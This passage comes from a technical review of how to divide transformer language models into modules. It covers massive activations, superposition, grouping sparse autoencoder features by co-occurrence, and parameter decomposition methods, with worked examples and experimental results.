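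Other directions are used by too many components to belong to any one module. Wang pooled the reading and writing weights of all the heads to find the directions they share most, then selected the two with the most information about position compared with information about token identity. Deleting the plane spanned by these two directions from GPT-2 Small's residual stream destroyed 92% of the model's copying ability, compared with 0.2% for a random plane, and raised its loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats.

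In the three Pythia models, deleting the chosen plane raised the loss by 8 to 10 nats, making predictions roughly as bad as random guesses from the vocabulary. This shows that the models depend on the plane, but not that the plane is specific to copying. A partition has to assign the plane's two dimensions to one module even though heads throughout the model use them.

### Large values and growing norms

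In many language models, a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than normal. They occur in some dimensions at particular tokens, most often the first one in the text. These massive activations typically appear in early layers, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that the residual stream then carries them through the network. When the researchers removed the residual connections, the large values still appeared but mostly did not spread.

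A few tokens with extreme activations can ruin an estimate of dependence. Suppose two coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1, except that both equal 1,000 on one token in a thousand. Their correlation is 0.999, for which the Gaussian formula gives a mutual information of 4.5 bits. The true value is 0.011 bits, because one coordinate gives no information about the other beyond whether the token is an outlier.

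Measures of how many directions a layer uses have the same weakness. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of entropy that is high when a text's token vectors spread evenly over many perpendicular directions. They proved that one very long vector forces it down. For example, 99 perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an entropy of 6.6 bits, but adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 lowers it to 0.002 bits. In Llama 3 8B, this entropy normally drops to 0.02 bits in the middle layers. When the researchers stopped the first MLP from writing to the first token, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits. Someone who saw only the normal figure might conclude that the middle layers had discarded nearly everything.

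Leaving out the first token is a simple remedy when it is the only outlier. Deleting the large dimensions is riskier, because models use them. When Wang removed the two largest dimensions from each of six models, the models' loss on ordinary text rose by 1.8 to 8.4 nats. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make the large dimensions unnecessary by giving small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the same kind of outlier appeared in the new channel.

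The stream also tends to grow with depth. If L layers each write an independent random vector of length 1, the sum has length about √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this to explain why later layers have to write larger vectors to have the same influence. Later layers don't always write large enough vectors to do this. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and stays small until the last few layers. By the earlier formula, the streams around those later layers will look more dependent on each other, so a fixed threshold for mutual information would merge late layers more readily than early ones.

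Scaling every activation vector to length 1, as Liu and Han did before running ICA, deals with both problems. It also roughly matches what the network does, since most current transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it. The entropy estimator in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also uses only the direction of activations.

But normalising also creates dependence. If we scale the stream to unit length and then divide it into two blocks, the squared lengths of the blocks add up to 1, so the length of one determines the length of the other. For continuous activations, this makes the mutual information between the blocks infinite, even if they were independent before scaling. Mutual information estimates from scaled and unscaled activations therefore aren't comparable.

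The normalisation inside the network has a similar effect, and there the interaction is real. Suppose a signal has strength 1 in a stream of length 10, so the next block reads it as 0.1. If another component writes a perpendicular vector of length 20, the stream's length grows to 22.4 and the block reads the same signal as 0.045. Two components can therefore change each other's influence even when their subspaces are orthogonal.

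### When are heads and layers still useful boundaries?

Heads and MLP blocks remain the usual units for tracing how a model produces a particular behaviour because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, their contributions to the stream add up. A researcher can subtract one head's output exactly, without estimating probabilities or choosing a rotation. This subtraction works well for finding which component wrote a piece of information, but less well when several heads share a computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues often found, or when other heads compensate for the one removed. The induction heads are an intermediate case, since five heads account for much of the copying but the full group is larger.

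Layers are poor modules, but the boundary between two layers is a good place to intervene because later layers receive information about the input only through the stream at that depth. Replacing the stream at every position with its values from another prompt therefore makes the model continue exactly as it would have on that prompt. By patching one position at a time at each depth, researchers can find which positions hold a piece of information and at what depth it moves, even if they don't know which directions carry it.

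## What does superposition do to module boundaries?

The two signals at 60 degrees spanned two dimensions, so a reader could still recover both using directions that weren't perpendicular. Superposition makes this impossible in general, because there are more features than dimensions. If a model represents 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, most of them have to share a subspace with others. Likewise, if a layer runs more circuits than it has neurons, some neurons belong to several circuits, which a partition doesn't allow.

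### Three features in a plane

In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart, say (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). In the first case, exactly one feature is active at a time, at strength 1, and each is active equally often. The first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −½ for the other two, so its entropy is 0.92 bits. The second coordinate has a different value for each feature, so it determines the first, and their mutual information is also 0.92 bits. As with the triangle in the discussion of irreducible features, no rotation lowers the mutual information. A dependence criterion therefore does not split the plane, which is correct because the features behave like one variable with three values.

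If the three features instead switch on and off independently, they are separate, and we would want three modules. But a dependence score barely distinguishes this case from the previous one, especially when the features are rarely active.

| Activity of the three features | Bits shared at the best angle | Modules we would want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exactly one active at a time | 0.92 | 1 |
| independent, each active on 50% of inputs | 1.00 | 3 |
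| never more than one active, each on 5% of inputs | 0.47 | 1 |
| independent, each active on 5% of inputs | 0.45 | 3 |
| independent Gaussian strengths, equal variance | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows the opposite failure. The two coordinates are independent at every angle, so the criterion accepts any split of the plane into two lines, and every such split mixes the features. No criterion could do better, because the squared cosines of the angles between any line and the three feature directions add up to 1.5. For a line that contained one feature and excluded the other two, they would add up to 1.

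### Does sparsity matter, or mutual exclusiveness?

Readings are also distorted when these features are active together. If two are active at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that compress many features into few dimensions, and found that superposition requires sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active.

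Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusiveness may be a more fundamental condition than sparsity. Three features that exclude one another can share a plane even if every input activates one of them, as in the first row of the table, but two rare features that always appear together would interfere every time. This matters for module boundaries because if only sparsity counted, any feature could overlap with any other, and there might be no orthogonal subspaces to find.

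Their toy networks partly support the argument. In the earlier network with two groups of 20 features, the groups started to overlap when each was inactive on three quarters of inputs instead of one quarter. Both groups are then active together on only 6% of inputs instead of 56%, so overlap does little harm. The network still reconstructed the features well, leaving 3.5% of their variance unexplained.

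The pattern also fails when dimensions are scarce. Huang and Hahn trained networks on four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, each inactive on a quarter of inputs.

| Dimensions | Unexplained variance | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.6% | the two large groups overlap |
| 12 | 6.6% | the groups are close to orthogonal |
| 16 | 1.6% | features within a group also become orthogonal |

A feature in a large group is active on 5% of inputs and one in a small group on 15%, so overlapping the large groups does less damage. The data have four independent groups, but the network with 10 dimensions doesn't contain four orthogonal subspaces to match them. Both conditions for this breakdown seem likely in a language model, since most groups of features are irrelevant to most tokens and dimensions are scarce. However, neighbor distance minimization found some well-separated variables in GPT-2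 Small, so the breakdown there can't be complete.

Features that are often active together can have overlapping directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so each word helped to reconstruct the other. This happened most when dimensions were scarce or when training penalised large weights. The weight penalty favours overlap because filtering out interference with a ReLU takes about one unit of squared weight per feature, whereas projecting correlated features onto a few shared directions takes about one unit per dimension.

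This doesn't contradict Huang and Hahn's toy results, because their feature groups were independent of one another. But real features are rarely independent. Two features may share a subspace because they never occur together or because they often do, and a researcher can't tell which from the overlap alone.

### Circuits that share neurons

Besides storing features in superposition, a network can perform computation in superposition, where it computes more functions than it has neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes how to build such a network from T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer. The large network has D neurons per layer, fewer than the T × d that the circuits would need separately.

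1. Copy each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network, chosen so that any two circuit neurons have at most one of these in common.
2. To read a circuit neuron's value, average over its S copies.
3. Reshuffle the assignments in every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

Suppose S is 6 and an active circuit shares a neuron with an inactive one. A sixth of the active circuit's signal then leaks into the reading for the inactive circuit. The inactive circuit's weights are still in the network, so they process the leaked signal in the next layer and pass some of it back to active circuits as noise. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on, so toy models with a single layer don't show them. The construction limits the noise by using ReLUs that stay at zero unless an active circuit uses them, which works as long as the leaks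 are small.

If z circuits are active at once, a network of width D can hold roughly D²/(z²d²) circuits of width d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, that would be 62,500 circuits, compared with 250 without sharing. In practice the limit is much lower, and even 557 circuits were hard to fit in a hand-coded test with the same widths. *Rotations in Superposition* reports this test, in which each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own angle once per layer. With one circuit active at a time, every circuit did better than guessing the mean on the first two rotations, and the average circuit did so on four of the five. With three active at once, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. Deeper in the network, errors activated neurons that should have been inactive, which let in more errors.

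The gap between the average and the worst circuit can be much wider than this. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

Researchers built these circuits by hand, and it has been harder to show that training produces similar ones. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) examines a toy network that appeared to compute the ReLUs of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The paper traces the network's advantage to a design accident, a noisy residual stream that mixed other inputs into the training targets. Without the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50.

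In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. With the square, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input feature activated 5.5 neurons on average, and each neuron served 10.9 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output was then always the one for the second feature, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

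These two networks are a useful test case for module finding because they have the same architecture and data. The one trained on squared error can use one neuron for each function it learns. The inputs are independent, so those neurons are too, and a partition into single neurons scores 0 bits. In the other network, two neurons have about one feature in common on average. If a neuron counts as on when at least one of its 11 features is positive, and each feature is positive on 1% of inputs, then two neurons with one feature in common share 0.005 bits of information. If both responded only to that feature, they would share 0.08 bits.

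The dependence is therefore weak and spread fairly evenly over all pairs of neurons, so there is no obvious place to draw a boundary. The same overlap affects ablation, because silencing all the neurons that serve one feature would also weaken about half of the other 99 features.

Circuits in large models may overlap less than this. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that a model such as GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits than neurons. Facts with the same answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, could share one circuit that outputs "Paris". Very early attempts to decompose GPT-2 Small's parameters also support this view.

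### Grouping sparse features instead

The usual reply to superposition is to stop partitioning neurons or dimensions and partition features. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where the directions dᵢ outnumber the dimensions, the strengths fᵢ are never negative, and most of them are zero on any one input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for having many active features. In the plane with three independent features, the autoencoder can list all three directions, and each can then have its own module. Some ambiguity remains when all three are active, because equal amounts of them cancel.

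A list of directions doesn't say which features belong together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network that represents a hand game in one subspace and a coin in another, orthogonal one. Extracting features gives five vectors and loses this grouping. Researchers therefore often group features by how they fire together. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

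1. Record whether each feature fired on each text sample.
2. Calculate the mutual information between every pair of features, and divide it by the square root of the product of their entropies.
3. Keep the top 1% of pairs as edges of a graph.
4. Run an algorithm that finds densely connected groups, and discard groups with fewer than four features.

This produced 814 groups. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that a similar method found 141 modules in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. These modules covered at least 96% of the features in use in each layer.

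In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B by co-occurrence, counting two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same 256 tokens. When they split the features into two groups, one was active on code and maths and the other on English prose. With three groups, the English group split into dialogue and long scientific papers. The boundaries differed somewhat across the five measures of co-occurrence they tried, but the code and maths group appeared with all five. Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than chance would predict.

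That may not contradict the idea that features which occur together become orthogonal. Two features can fire in the same 256 tokens without ever firing on the same token, so they may still be mutually exclusive in Huang and Hahn's sense.

The length of this window also matters because pairwise statistics on single tokens will miss groups of rare, mutually exclusive features, which are the groups that Huang and Hahn expect to form subspaces. Two features that each fire on 1% of tokens share 0.08 bits of mutual information if they always fire together, but only 0.00015 bits if they never do.

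Some groups of features do have the effects their contents suggest. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. When they ablated the group for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model gave Abuja instead of Beijing as the capital. Swaps like this worked 96% of the time for countries, 75% for words to be translated and 48% for verbs. However, the prompts were short, and any two features that fire only on "China" will correlate almost perfectly in a short prompt. The method might therefore find much less distinct groups in ordinary text.

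### Are sparse features the right units?

Grouping features by co-occurrence assumes that the list of features is the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders of different sizes converge on the same list. Earlier work had found feature splitting, in which one feature of a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, one of which responded to digits.

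Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones for GPT-2 Small. Some features improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, while others made it worse because they duplicated something already there. An autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 without a close match in one with 768, so the smaller autoencoder's set of features was incomplete.

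Leask and colleagues found a different problem in the larger lists. When they trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions from a list of 49,152 features, many of the directions turned out to be combinations. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. These breakdowns explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they are incomplete too. But a language model given a description of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

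The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active.

The choice of features determines which modules a researcher finds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common. With six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, putting the colours in one module and the shapes in another gives a between-module total correlation of 0 bits. With nine features, one for each combination, every way of dividing them into three groups of three scores 1.17 bits. Grouping by colour then scores no better than grouping by shape or at random, so the measure no longer separates colour from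 shape, even though the network is the same.

Context can also make co-occurrence unreliable by changing which features are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and looked at the features active on the noun. If features worked like a list of properties, the adjective would add some and remove none. Sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to this on synthetic data, but in language models some of the noun's original features switched off. Features that represent the same object in different descriptions may therefore rarely fire together, and co-occurrence would put them in different modules.

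Co-occurrence can also prevent an autoencoder from finding the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds that one training algorithm recovers the true features only if their co-occurrence is below a threshold. Features in the same module are likely to co-occur most, so they may be the hardest to separate.

Language models may not need this expansion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Unlike those features, neurons don't depend on the size of a second network. Parameter components come from a second round of training, but Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting among them than among the activation-based features they used for comparison.

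## Should the parameters be split instead of the activations?

Neurons, subspaces and sparse features are all ways of dividing up activations. Activations show what a network represents on a given input, but they don't always reveal how the weights compute it. In the earlier arithmetic example, no statistic of the activations could distinguish the two wirings, but their weights differ because only one wiring has a connection from part B to part C.

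A split of activations can also change with the data, even if the network stays the same. If all the photographs came from cloudy days, a statistical criterion would no longer merge the neurons that count ducks with those that count shadows.

Methods that learn sparse features have another problem. A transcoder, for example, is a second network that approximates an MLP block using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It has a different architecture from the block and is usually much wider, so it may produce the same outputs in a different way.

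In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the weights instead. Their method writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of simpler vectors, called parameter components. They argue that although a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single vector of weights would still implement that fact. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but not on others. This applies the earlier idea of degeneracy, the freedom to change parameters without changing outputs, to one input at a time.

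### From whole weight vectors to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), works as follows:

1. Create a number of vectors, each as long as the full list of weights, and train them to add up to the network's weights.
2. On each input, use gradients to estimate how much each vector affects the output.
3. Add up only the vectors with the highest estimates, and train the resulting network to reproduce the original output.
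4. Penalise vectors whose weight matrices have a high rank, meaning that they write to many independent directions.

The method recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy networks. The correct answer is less certain for one of them, the compressed network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, because its advantage later turned out to come from a design accident.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in an earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each vector takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose in advance how many vectors to keep per input, and only a narrow range of settings works. The method also uses gradients to estimate how much each vector matters, but gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing one.

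Their replacement, from June 2025, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

Subcomponent c reads the activation x along direction V_c and writes along direction U_c, so it outputs (V_c · x)U_c. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but each of its subcomponents is specified by only 1,536 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

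A separate network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so necessary ones stay intact while the others vary. Training also penalises changes in the output and high values of g. On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, five of the 20 subcomponents learned one feature each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

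Bushnaq and colleagues scaled this approach up to a whole language model in April 2026 with adversarial parameter decomposition. They set four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights. A leftover term for each matrix makes up any difference and always counts as unimportant.
- Only a few components are causally important on any one input.
- The others can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
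- Each component is simple.

### A two-component example

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix is the identity, so it copies its inputs. In the data, only one input is active at a time. We can write the matrix as a sum of two rank-one matrices in many ways, including these two:

- A = [1 0; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 0 1]
- C = [1 1; 0 0] and D = [0 −1; 0 1]

| Component | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
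| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

Both pairs add up to the identity. With A and B, each input needs only one component, and removing any amount of the other doesn't change the output. With C and D, the input (0, 1) needs both. If the inputs are equally common, C and D use 1.5 components on average, compared with one for A and B, so the second requirement selects A and B.

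This choice depends on the data. If both inputs were always active, we would need two components every time, whichever pair we used, so we would have no reason to prefer A and B. Splitting the weights therefore reduces the dependence on data but doesn't remove it.

The third requirement rules out lookup tables. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1 and its input is either 1 or 2. We can split the weight into P = 1, Q = 1 and a leftover of −1, then call P important on the first input and Q important on the second. Removing everything unimportant always leaves the right output, so the split meets the first two requirements. The same trick could give every input in a dataset its own component. But on the first input, removing only Q gives 0 instead of 1, because P and the leftover cancel, and removing only the leftover gives 2.

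A rank-one component can still contain more than one mechanism. If a network outputs x₁ + x₂ and only one input is active at a time, its weight matrix (1, 1) has rank one but contains two separate mechanisms. Each input needs only one component whether or not the matrix is split, so counting the components each input needs doesn't favor splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty of n log₂(1 + n) for a component that is important n times in a batch. If each input is active 100 times, splitting the matrix into two components lowers the total penalty from 1,530 to 1,332.

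### Why use adversarial ablations?

There are too many combinations of ablations to check them all, and random samples can miss the most damaging ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also train against an adversary that adjusts the ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to change the output as much as possible. When they left out this adversarial training, an adversary could still find ablations that made predictions worse than random guessing.

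One of their case studies shows how misleading a weaker test can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction when they removed all the others, and found a set of six. It gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. But when the adversary could choose which other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they included the adversary in the search, they found a set of 150, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the worst case. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but the full model also has pathways that favour other words, and something has to suppress those.

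However, an unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 inactive circuits in superposition each add noise to an output, half raising it by 0.01 and half lowering it by 0.01. Keeping or removing all of them leaves the output unchanged, but an adversary could shift it by 0.5 by keeping only the circuits that raise it. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it can succeed only by exploiting systematic flaws.

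Their decomposition is only moderately robust by this test. The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Decomposing a small language model

The model has 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 28 million outside the embeddings. They provided 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices. Training used 9,972 of them, and on average 205 were causally important at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when they keep only some subcomponents. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

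| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, without leftover terms | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model back to the level it had reached after about an eighth of its training, so the 205 subcomponents leave out a good deal of what it learned.

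Bushnaq and colleagues found that replacing all four MLP blocks with parameter subcomponents harmed predictions less than replacing them with ordinary transcoders that had the same number of active parts. This held for all three ways they counted parts. But they had trained the subcomponents to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the subcomponents' advantage disappeared. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the subcomponents.

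However, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when those transcoders received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, instead of the original model's activations they had been trained on. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. This supports the subcomponents more strongly than the first comparison does, because a faithful copy of a layer should work with either kind of input.

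The evidence on feature splitting is also mixed in quality. One fairly convincing result is that when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available features. They also found that 57.0% of transcoder features in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents. This result is weaker because subcomponents from different runs often don't resemble each other closely enough to match even once.

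### Attention computations that span several heads

An attention head decides how much one position attends to another by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second. If the residual stream is x at the first position and y at the second, the score is (W_Q x) · (W_K y). Splitting both matrices into subcomponents turns this into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (V_c · x)(U_c · U_d)(V_d · y),

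where c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents. (The model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, which this formula leaves out.) The reading directions V are the same for every head in a layer, but each head has its own part of U. The same pair can therefore influence several heads at once.

In the model's second layer, one such pair is important on almost every token and makes heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. If heads were the units, the natural module would be the head that shows this behavior most clearly, giving about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but the experiment shows that the behavior is spread across several heads.

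The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is important on about 16% of tokens (punctuation, line breaks and some common words). This pair makes most heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, some nearby and others far back. Splitting by head would spread each behaviour across several modules and mix the two within single heads.

The heads still do partly separate work. Those involved in attending to recent tokens read mostly different subspaces of the residual stream, so they seem to attend by the same rule but move different information. Other behaviours are more localised. For example, a pair that connects verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" acts mainly in one head and slightly in another.

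### Editing subcomponents by hand

Each subcomponent has one reading direction and one writing direction, so researchers can try to change what it does without retraining. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

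The edit worked, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples had fewer side effects, both near the emoticons and elsewhere. They used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They also admit that they picked a task for which the model has a few dedicated subcomponents.

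Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made a more precise edit in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They decomposed only the parts of a 12-layer model that process two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". In each of two matrices, they took one subcomponent specific to each line and swapped the two subcomponents' writing directions. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while most of its other predictions barely changed. They tried only these two swaps, and training had not optimised for either, so the result is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something real in the model.

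### Grouping by description length

A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues group them into larger components. They use the minimum description length principle, which prefers whatever grouping gives the shortest description. For k components, the cost is

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

Component i contains rᵢ subcomponents and is important at sᵢ positions, where a position counts if any of those subcomponents is important there. Naming one of k components takes log₂ k bits. The other term represents the length of the weights, which someone has to read to understand what happens at a position, and α sets how much this length counts.

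The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the merges that lower the objective most, but sometimes picks a slightly worse one to avoid getting stuck. Once only one group is left, it goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective. One component found this way covers left angle brackets and includes subcomponents from two layers.

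For example, suppose there are 1,024 components, and two with one subcomponent each are important at 100 positions, 90 of which they share. Kept separate, they cost 200 × (10 + α). Merged, they are important at 110 positions and cost about 110 × (10 + 2α). Merging is cheaper if α is below 45. More generally, if two equally common subcomponents share a fraction q of their positions, merging pays when

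α < [q / (1 − q)] × (log₂ k) / 2.

Total correlation also favours putting parts in the same module when they are used together, but it measures something different. The table compares that limit on α with the mutual information between the two subcomponents' on-off patterns of importance.

| When the two subcomponents are important | Mutual information | Merge if α is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each at 1% of positions, 90% of them shared | 0.06 bits | 45 |
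| each at 90% of positions, independently | 0 bits | 45 |
| each at half of positions, never together | 1 bit | never merge |
| both at every position | 0 bits | always merge |

Description length counts shared use without subtracting the overlap expected by chance, so it can merge two common subcomponents that are independent. It also never merges mutually exclusive subcomponents, so it would split Huang and Hahn's feature groups, which total correlation keeps together.

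The two criteria also use different data. Total correlation is usually computed from activations, whether or not they affect the output, while the other criterion uses causal importance. For example, the query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" responds strongly to most of these verbs, including the "is" in "she is". But it is usually important only if a word such as "it" or "there" came before, because otherwise no key matches the query. Its activity would therefore link it to verbs in general, even though the model uses it for a particular construction.

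Neither criterion rules out the trivial partition by itself. With α = 0, a single component containing everything has zero penalty, because log₂ 1 = 0. For the language model's 9,972 subcomponents, keeping them all separate has a lower penalty than merging them all only if α exceeds about 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. Their algorithm also compares importance only at the same position in a text, so it may miss query and key subcomponents that work together across different positions.

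### Cost and settings

Decomposing even a model this small took a lot of computation. Based on its stated dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version extracted the subcomponents that process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

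The results also depend on several settings. The penalty on causal importance and the learning rates of the decomposition and its adversary usually need the most tuning for each new model. If the penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses and no longer reproduces the model well, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once.

The method also relies on different inputs using different weights. A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' online announcement objected that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active on many tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find circuits that are nearly always in use, as it did with attention to recent tokens. But it would struggle to separate several such circuits in the same layer, and it couldn't separate circuits that are always used together.

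### Are these the true mechanisms?

If a network had a single correct decomposition, repeated runs of the decomposition method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 when each replaced a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many equally good decompositions exist.

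Some disagreement between runs is harmless. In the two-component example, if both inputs are always active, A with B and C with D are equally valid descriptions of one two-dimensional mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that different runs may split such mechanisms differently. The decomposition also depends on the data. On the two lines of Python code, their method used 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition used at least 1,708 on the same inputs. This is partly because subcomponents that always act together on such narrow data can merge into one.

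Redundancy is a more serious problem. If two mechanisms each produce the same answer, one can count as important and the other as removable, because removing the second doesn't change the output while the first is present. The penalty on importance encourages this. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs that their CSS decomposition had missed some duplicates this way. Someone trying to erase dangerous knowledge from a model might then delete one copy and leave the other working.

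It is also unclear which description length researchers should minimise. Sparse features give short descriptions of activations, and parameter components give short descriptions of the weights in use. But researchers want to understand the computation, which includes how the components interact at nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a simple computation, and that there is no general measure of a component's computational simplicity. Their diagrams show how strongly subcomponents influence one another on a prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

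*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes splitting activations and weights together, so that each weight component reads some features and writes others. It objects that earlier methods don't explicitly tie their weight components to the features a network represents. The paper uses its method to recover mechanisms in the weights behind the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

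## How can a proposed split be tested?

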